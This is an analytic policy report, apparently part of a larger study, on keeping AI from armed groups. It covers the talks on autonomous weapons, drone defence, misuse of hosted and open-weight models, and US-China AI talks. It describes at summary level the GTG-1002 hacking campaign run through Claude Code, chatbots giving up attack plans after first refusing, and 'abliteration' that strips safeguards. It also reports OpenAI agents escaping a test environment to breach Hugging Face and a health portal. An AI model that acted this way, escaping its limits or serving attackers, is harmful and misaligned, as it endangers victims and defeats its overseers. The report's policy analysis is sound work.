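Governments have discussed AI-guided weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has met since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and attack targets on their own.

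GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the group took into its final year, has no clause on armed groups, but several provisions would affect them indirectly. It says that the laws of war impose obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals", which includes rebels in a civil war. States would refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and would have to suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction. The transfer provision leaves a large gap, because a government could give a rebel force an autonomous drone that can be used lawfully, and the force could then use it unlawfully.

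A new protocol also may not bind rebels. In 2001 the convention's members extended it to civil wars and bound "each party to the conflict", but the amendment lets later protocols set their own scope, so negotiators would have to decide whether to include armed groups. So far they have focused on how armies should use these weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) notes that many governments welcomed separate consultations in New York in May 2025 partly as a chance to discuss the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors.

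The 2026 meetings produced a common text but no treaty. At the March session, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the draft, while the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In August the Red Cross asked for stronger rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire them (ICRC, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). The ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", which is the test in Geneva Call's mine deed. If states adopted the ban, Geneva Call could put the same words in a deed for armed groups to sign.

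The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The chair's list of what the agreed text covers included human control and accountability but did not mention armed groups. Türkiye said on the day of adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and should not be a step towards a binding treaty (United Nations).

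The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise to make it binding, Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

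A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where Russia has no veto (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Bruun and colleagues point out that these governments could move the talks there or outside the UN, as campaigners and supportive governments did to get the mine ban. A treaty made that way would probably not include Russia or the United States.

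### Would a ban disarm only the law-abiding?

An army that obeyed a ban on drones that attack without human control might face an armed group that ignored it. The group's drones would keep flying when jammed and could hunt soldiers without a pilot, while the army would have to keep a person in control of every attack. The ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a lawful drone into a forbidden one.

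How much the army would lose depends on the ban. The ICRC's version would still allow autonomous attacks on things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and radars. An army could presumably also let its defences shoot down incoming attack drones automatically, since those are objects. It would lose the ability to send out machines that find and kill people on their own. That is a real loss against fighters who have no tanks or radars, but the army would keep its piloted drones, aircraft and artillery, which few armed groups can match. LB.ua reports that Ukraine, which depends on drones as much as any country and is fighting a larger army, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

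Supporters of a ban reply that armed groups get much of their technology from states, through sponsorship, capture, smuggling and copying. If armies do not order autonomous weapons that target people, companies will make fewer of them and groups will have fewer to steal or copy. The mine ban is good evidence for this, because it cut armed groups' supply of factory-made mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

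The reply is stronger for complete military systems than for guidance software, because farms, film crews and delivery companies want drones that recognise objects and avoid obstacles, and a programmer can adapt a civilian tracking program for an attack. A ban would probably delay groups like the Houthis and Hezbollah more than a faction that builds its own drones. A ban would still be worth having, since the longest-range and deadliest attacks have come from groups with state help. But Russia and Ukraine are already producing AI-guided drones in quantity, and the longer a ban takes, the more of these drones there will be to copy.

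### Controlling parts, checking buyers and shooting drones down

Controls on parts have had limited success. China's restrictions made some components more expensive and harder to get in Ukraine, but Ukraine still produced more than a million drones in 2024. An armed group needs far fewer drones and can buy the parts in small lots that attract less attention. The computers that run AI guidance are hard to control for the same reason. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that it had found Nvidia computing modules in Russian attack drones, although American rules forbid their export to Russia. Controls probably work better on specialised parts with few makers, such as engines for long-range drones, and on shipments that navies can intercept, such as those sent by sea to groups like the Houthis.

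Sellers could catch some buyers earlier. Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi businessman who had lived in Wales, used his companies to obtain drone equipment for the Islamic State from ordinary commercial suppliers until an American airstrike killed him in December 2015. A supplier that checked who would use the equipment and where might have refused an order or reported it. As with synthetic DNA, reporting a suspicious order may be more useful than refusing it, but suspicious drone orders are harder to recognise because an armed group's order looks just like a farmer's.

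Manufacturers can also limit what a drone does after the sale. In 2017 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used its software to block flights over much of Iraq and Syria. Users could get around the block by modifying the software or building drones from parts, and there is no good public estimate of how many attacks it prevented.

Air defence has the clearest record against armed groups' drones. In Myanmar, resistance groups used cheap drones to win unprecedented victories against fortified army bases. According to Horsey and colleagues, the army then reduced the rebels' advantage, but did not eliminate it, by getting Chinese and Russian support, using more drones of its own and deploying countermeasures. This is encouraging for defenders in general, though the defender here was a military junta that also bombs civilians.

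Attackers still benefit from sending many drones. If a base stops nine drones in ten, a group that sends ten has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* puts the price of small commercial drones at under $1,000, so ten cost less than $10,000, while a single air-defence missile can cost many times that. Jammers are cheaper, but they do little against drones that are controlled through a cable or steer themselves to the target. As more groups adopt either method, defenders will need guns, nets and interceptor drones, which an army can install at its main bases but not in every village that a group might attack.

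## AI models in the hands of attackers: hosted services and open-weight releases

An armed group can get a capable general-purpose AI model in two main ways. It can use a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on the developer's computers, or it can download an open-weight model and run it on a machine it owns or rents. A developer that hosts its model can monitor accounts, ban users and make the model refuse requests. It has no such control over copies that others run, whether they downloaded the weights with permission or stole them.

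### A hacking campaign through a hosted model

In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

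The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one stage the company describes, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The hackers mostly used open-source security tools that anyone can get, but they built their own system to run many copies of the model at once.

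Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and money could now potentially attempt attacks on this scale. That may be true, but GTG-1002 is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic also describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The model's errors also slowed the hackers, who had to check its results because it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

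Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, then improved its software for detecting similar activity. The bans stopped the hackers from using Claude through those accounts, but some break-ins had already succeeded, and banning an account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also found signs that the hackers had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams. The group could have moved to another company's model, where Anthropic would not have seen it.

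Hosting did give investigators a record of the attack from the attacker's side, which they rarely have. In the repeated game, poor attribution makes cheating more attractive, and a company that keeps records of requests improves the chance of tracing attacks made through its service. The records may still not be enough to hold a government responsible. Anthropic's report does not set out the evidence linking GTG-1002 to China, and sponsorship alone would not make the break-ins legally China's acts. But if Anthropic is right about the sponsor, a treaty between governments could constrain this group, because the sponsor could tell it to stop.

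### What a host can miss

GTG-1002 was conspicuous because at its peak it sent thousands of requests, several per second. An armed group that asks a few questions a day looks much like any other customer.

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in north-eastern Nigeria. They said the group had used the leading commercial AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, develop tactics, study failed attacks and improve its security. Some of the requests would have seemed harmless to a company that didn't know their purpose. For example, fighters wanted to learn how to jump a motorcycle so that they could cross defensive trenches.

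The interviews show what former members remember and believe, but not how much deadlier AI made the group. Juelich acknowledges that none of the cases has reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. She also reports that the Houthis used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. Neither group has a sponsor that could reliably be held accountable for such use of AI, and Boko Haram has no state sponsor.

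Chatbots' refusals can fail even when the request is obviously dangerous. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got attack plans from all four hosted chatbots it tested, although each had refused at first. The companies can at least fix such a failure for every customer at once.

Developers' published safety reports also give uneven attention to terrorism. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of forbidden content, and that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes it as a testing scenario. Neither report defines the term. Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

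### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can change them so that the model no longer refuses requests. Specialists call this "abliteration". It is often cheap, and people share the modified models on the same websites that distribute the originals.

The average time for a stripped version of a new open-weight model to appear online has also fallen, from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three now, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of research by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 out of 100 on the organisation's safety test, and a stripped version scored 3.

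Stripping can make a model worse at other tasks, and the effect is less certain for the largest models. Size is also an obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is far too big for a home computer. But a company in a country with lax rules could run a stripped copy and sell access to it. Such abilities may also reach ordinary hardware soon. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the abilities of the best AI systems within a year or less, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

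Attackers do not always need to remove a model's safeguards to get help with harmful requests. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the safety non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai can add protections to the version of GLM-5.2 it hosts, but these do not apply to downloaded copies.

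### Testing models on requests from terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps technology companies and governments deal with terrorist activity online, launched the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. The organisation put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models. According to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases they objected but answered anyway. Two open-weight models that outsiders had stripped of their safety training complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

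Tech Against Terrorism judged the uplift itself. For each question, it ran equivalent web searches automatically, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. For questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it also considered accuracy, since a confident wrong answer gives no help. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley, explains this method in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. He does not say whether people or another AI model did the grading, or how often different graders agreed. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in the result, because it wants developers to adopt its categories in their own tests. Until outsiders repeat the grading, "about a third" is best read as one organisation's estimate.

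The test was narrow, which probably makes the models look safer than they are. It covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, using single questions in English with no follow-up. Hadley therefore calls the figures a lower bound. That is reasonable for how often models would help a persistent user, but the figures are weak evidence about casualties, because nobody in the test tried to carry out an attack. In the 2025 biology trial, novices with AI advice still mostly failed in the laboratory.

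The average also matters less than it seems to, because an attacker chooses which model to use. Leaving out the two stripped models would reduce the share of answers that were not full refusals from 43 to about 39 per cent, if every model got the same number of questions. For someone who knows where to download a stripped model, the relevant figures are those two models' shares, 89 and 100 per cent. The other 25 models matter to that person only if they are more capable or easier to use.

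The protections were also uneven. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, avoiding detection and autonomous operations. Terrorists spend much more of their time on these activities than on building bombs, which fits what former Boko Haram members told Juelich.

In October, Tech Against Terrorism published a larger edition of its test, covering 134 models, in which closed models did better on average than open ones, ENTER.CO reports. Two models passed completely, and 81 failed, meaning that they gave at least one complete answer about a mass-casualty attack or scored below 90 out of 100. The organisation had concluded from the pilot that whether a model was open or closed did not separate safe models from unsafe ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, had ranked safest, and two models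 from the French company Mistral had ranked lowest apart from the stripped ones. That conclusion was weak because the pilot included only four closed models. Attackers can still use a highly ranked model, as GTG-1002 and the Houthis did with Claude.

The terrorism scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but thinks it makes stripped models more worrying, because they have those qualities and can be used without an account that a company could monitor. He argues persuasively that terrorists would choose these models, but he does not show that the models would make their attacks succeed more often.

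Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 publicly known plots and attacks in which someone got practical help from an AI system, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. Nearly all of those deaths might have happened without AI, but the number is unknown.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index and compares when closed and open-weight models reached the same score. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

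The lag in hacking ability matters more for defence. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got as far on this network as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did not get as far as a mid-range closed model released seven months before it.

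| Who measured | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best available | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

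The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows do not prove that the hacking gap has widened again. The true gap may also be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues separately that standard tests run models in a simple setup rather than with the more elaborate tools that developers train them to use.

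The lag between closed and open-weight models can also change suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, improved at hacking by some of the largest margins AISI had seen. At a lag of four to seven months, comparable open-weight models would appear between August and November. AISI warned that its results did not predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. In a joint test with AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten tries. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack, so the result shows more danger to small, badly protected networks than to a bank's network.

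### What a few months buy the defenders

During the lag, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can find them with a model that has no safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly the repairs reach the computers that need them.

In a hypothetical example, a software company uses a closed model to find a flaw in January and publishes a repair in February, which a hospital installs in May. If open-weight models lag the closed model by four months, they can find the flaw in May, the same month the hospital installs the repair. If the lag is seven months, the hospital installs the repair three months before open-weight models can find the flaw.

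A published repair can reveal a flaw to attackers, whereas the calculation assumes they have to find it themselves. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn public repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. In the example, an attacker could then strike the hospital from February, no matter how far behind the open-weight models were in January. Defenders would need to shorten the time between publishing a repair and installing it, which is easier for a browser maker than for a hospital with old equipment.

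Closed models give only a few months' warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, and some defences take years to build. The American government has been working on DNA screening since 2010, for example, and its rules are still not fully in force. Vaccines and emergency hospital stocks also take longer than a few months to build up. If an open-weight model became able to help a skilled attacker make a biological weapon, this warning would probably come too late for governments that had not already started to prepare.

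### The argument over open release

There are good reasons to support open-weight models. A company can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and nobody can withdraw the model or change it without notice. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Poorer countries that will never train a leading model can run an open-weight model under their own laws. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to model weights.

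Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defense. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had relied on open models because it lacked access to sufficiently capable closed ones. If only closed models were good enough, defenders would depend on a few companies' decisions about whom to serve.

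Opponents of open-weight release mostly argue that it is irreversible, because a published model stays in circulation with every flaw it had when it was released. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Hugging Face has in the opposite one. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot.

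A developer can also argue that its release adds little because a similar model is already available. This is often true of each release on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, the best freely available model keeps improving and no developer has a reason to stop releasing new ones.

Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the danger depends on what the model can do. For most models the benefits are large and the extra danger is small, since attackers can already get much of the same help elsewhere. The argument for withholding weights is strongest when a model would give attackers an ability that they cannot get from existing open-weight models and that defenders have not prepared for. A developer could still offer such a model as a hosted service and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, but it waited only eleven days. AISI and CAISI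 published their joint assessment in that time, and no rule required the company to take account of it.

Hadley, writing for CTC at West Point, wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before they publish a model, and to disclose the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is very capable, he would support a controlled release or none. He knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test. The rule would be useful because it would take developers little effort and give governments information they lack now. It would work only if the developers of the strongest open-weight models adopted it. The leading developers are Chinese, and the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not cover open-weight releases.

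After a model is released, governments can still regulate the companies that distribute and run it. Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models and wants action against the stripped copies. By November 2026 it had found nearly 30,000 of these on Hugging Face, according to Head Topics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*. Australia's online safety regulator agreed that Hugging Face should do more to exclude unsafe models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face replied that open-weight models have many legitimate uses, and that AI laboratories should instead remove terrorist material from their training data.

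Removing copies of models with their safeguards stripped out from the most popular hosting website would stop some impulsive users, though a determined group could get them elsewhere. For the largest models, customer checks by the companies that run them would probably be more useful, because few attackers own the necessary hardware. A cloud company that notices a new customer running a stripped model at scale has reason to ask questions. Neither measure would stop a group from running a small model on a laptop.

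### What AI could do to the gains from a treaty

Kempkey and colleagues use three factors (attempts, success rate and severity). Multiplying invented values for these factors illustrates how AI could cancel out a treaty's benefits.

Suppose armed groups make ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack causes 1,000 casualties. The expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 casualties a year. Governments then sign a peace treaty and stop sponsoring four of the attempts, which reduces the figure to 60. If AI doubles the success rate of the remaining six, the figure rises to 120, which is higher than before the treaty.

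| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, no AI | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| Treaty ends four sponsored attempts | 6 | 1% | 60 |
| Treaty, and AI doubles the success rate | 6 | 2% | 120 |
| AI doubles the success rate, no treaty | 10 | 2% | 200 |
| Treaty, and supply controls keep AI from half of the remaining attackers | 6 | 1.5% on average | 90 |

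The treaty is still worth having, because without it there would be 200 casualties a year. It prevents more casualties after AI arrives (80 a year) than before (40), because each attempt it stops is more dangerous. If sponsored groups are more capable than the others, as GTG-1002 probably was, the treaty is worth even more.

AI cancels the treaty's gain if it raises the success rate of the remaining attempts by more than two-thirds (10/6 ≈ 1.67). The biology trial's central estimate for a typical laboratory task, a factor of 1.4, would leave expected casualties at 84. The trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 would give 44 to 157. Novices' laboratory tasks are a poor stand-in for terrorist attacks, but there is no better measurement, so nobody knows whether AI's actual effect exceeds the threshold.

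The number of attempts could also rise, because AI can give a person working alone some of the guidance that once required accomplices. If the six attempts became nine, the expected harm with AI would be 180. Kempkey and colleagues also expect more attempts, but stress that they are judging the direction of each change, not its size.

A government would also struggle to tell from experience whether the treaty or the controls were working. With six attempts a year at a 2 per cent chance each, at least one attack succeeds in about 11 per cent of years (1 − 0.98⁶). The government could therefore go several years without a successful attack under any row of the table, and might conclude that supply controls were unnecessary. By then, developers could have published several more generations of models that nobody can withdraw.

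## The US-China talks of 2026: two rivals and a shared interest in denying AI to others

American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest AI models, both hosted and open-weight, so their governments are better placed than any others to keep such models from armed groups. In May 2026 the United States announced that the two governments would try to do this. By the end of November they had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they had apparently published no measure aimed at armed groups.

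### From Beijing to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the meeting stalled because the two delegations' political and technical members did not match. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

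Before President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials said the leaders would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious software flaws, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system. On 14 May, during the summit, AsiaOne reported that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described the aim in rather one-sided terms, saying the Americans would put "US best practices, US values" into the models and then roll them out to the world.

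The Chinese account was more general. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) says the May summit produced an agreement to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the governments formalised the dialogue in September.

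On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington followed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text was nearly identical but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term. Neither passage mentions non-state actors. The closest China came to mentioning them was a line in its account of the leaders' conversation that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

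Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for better communication about safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

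Bessent reported a more specific result the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that chose and killed one soldier by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

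| Summit | What the governments published about AI | What Bessent said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No formal agreement | A protocol would keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The United States had proposed notices of incidents that threaten national security |
| Shenzhen, November | One sentence from Xi, in China's account | Humans must be involved in major military decisions made with AI |

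It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI exchange that both governments had scheduled for November. If they did, they seem to have published nothing from it. Neither government had publicly defined an "incident" or named the office that would answer the other's call.

### From terrorists to runaway agents

Between May and September, the main worry shifted from people misusing AI to AI systems acting without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the two countries would likely use the new channel if, for example, an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, gave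 the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included deliberate attacks, which would still cover attacks by terrorists.

The November pledge moved further from the original purpose because it covers only the two countries' armed forces. It does not bind armed groups that fly autonomous drones.

The change of subject is understandable. If an American company's agent entered the control system of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had sent it, and a nuclear power that believes it is under attack is more dangerous than most armed groups. But the channel could also help against an armed group trying to cause such confusion. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* describes an attacker who strikes one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. A phone call could correct the mistake only if the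 caller has evidence.

Suppose hackers black out an American city through servers in China, and American officials think the Chinese government and a criminal gang are equally likely to be responsible. Beijing calls to deny it, but a guilty government would do the same, so the call alone leaves the probability that Beijing did it at 50 per cent. Beijing then sends account records that point to a gang. If an innocent government could produce convincing records six times in ten, and a guilty one could fake them one time in ten, that probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent. The numbers are invented for illustration. The channel is only as useful as the records each government can get from its own companies.

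Triolo says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other about them. Trump has been reluctant to add rules. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He later told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint.

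Hotlines between the two countries also have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call.

### Why rivals could agree on this

The United States and China could keep AI from terrorists without slowing their own laboratories or armies, whereas most arms control requires rivals to give up weapons they could use against each other. Each country would also suffer from many attacks on the other. A virus released in one would spread to the other. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an argument that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would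 affect the whole world as the COVID pandemic did.

Game theorists would call this an assurance game, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Suppose each country would lose 10 from an AI-assisted attack and 3 from rules strict enough to prevent it. Terrorists can use a model from either country, so the rules work only if both adopt them. If both do, each loses 3, and if neither does, each loses 10. If only one does, it loses 13, from the rules and the attack together.

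Neither government gains by cheating while the other keeps the deal, because the cheater's loss would rise from 3 to 10. This makes the deal easier to keep than a peace treaty, where a surprise attack may be tempting. But a government that doubts the other is enforcing its rules will not enforce its own, so each needs to see what the other is doing.

The two countries already cooperate against other criminals. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, their police recently solved several drug cases together, including some involving the chemicals used to make drugs, and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. These cases are an encouraging precedent for controlling the supply of AI, though chemicals are easier to intercept than model files.

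### What American and Chinese experts recommended

Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Before the May summit, Brookings published essays by two American and two Chinese participants on AI misuse by non-state actors. Chan wrote the lead essay and made three proposals:

- The two countries would agree on safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. This would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country.
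- They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, such as what they asked for, how they behaved and who they might be.
- They would set up emergency channels and use them regularly in quiet periods, so that officials know each other before a crisis.

The Chinese participants broadly agreed but added conditions. Qi Haotian wanted small, practical steps on specific dangers, without rules that hold back poorer countries' use of AI. Zheng Lefeng thought cooperation between the two countries was necessary but far from enough, because attackers would turn to the least regulated systems elsewhere. He proposed starting with agreed "red lines" and taking them to the UN. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supported Chan's proposals but doubted that they would work unless the major powers stopped directing advanced technology against one another. He ended by urging China and Taiwan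 to find a formula for coexistence, which is a demanding condition for steps as modest as sharing a list of suspicious accounts.

Qi's gradual approach seems the most practical, since police in the two countries can exchange a warning about a suspected bomb-maker without settling anything about Taiwan. But it would take time, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### What stands in the way

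The assurance game has a different outcome if strict rules harm one country more than an attack would. If the harm to China is 12, China does better without strict rules whatever the United States does, and the United States then has no reason to adopt its own.

Open-weight models are part of China's diplomacy, so rules that restrict their release could reduce Beijing's influence and lose Chinese companies customers. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and offered it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Yet MacCarthy and Schonander report that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably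 than American models did.

They advise both governments to keep open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of the talks. This would probably help keep the talks going, but it would leave out open-weight models, which an armed group is most likely to use if it wants to avoid a company's monitoring. Negotiators could still discuss which tests a developer should run before publishing a model's weights, without discussing whether it may publish them.

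A new American rule on chip sales causes a different problem, because it gives Beijing reason to suspect that any checks on who rents computing power, even those meant to catch armed groups, are aimed at Chinese companies. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip sales and extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

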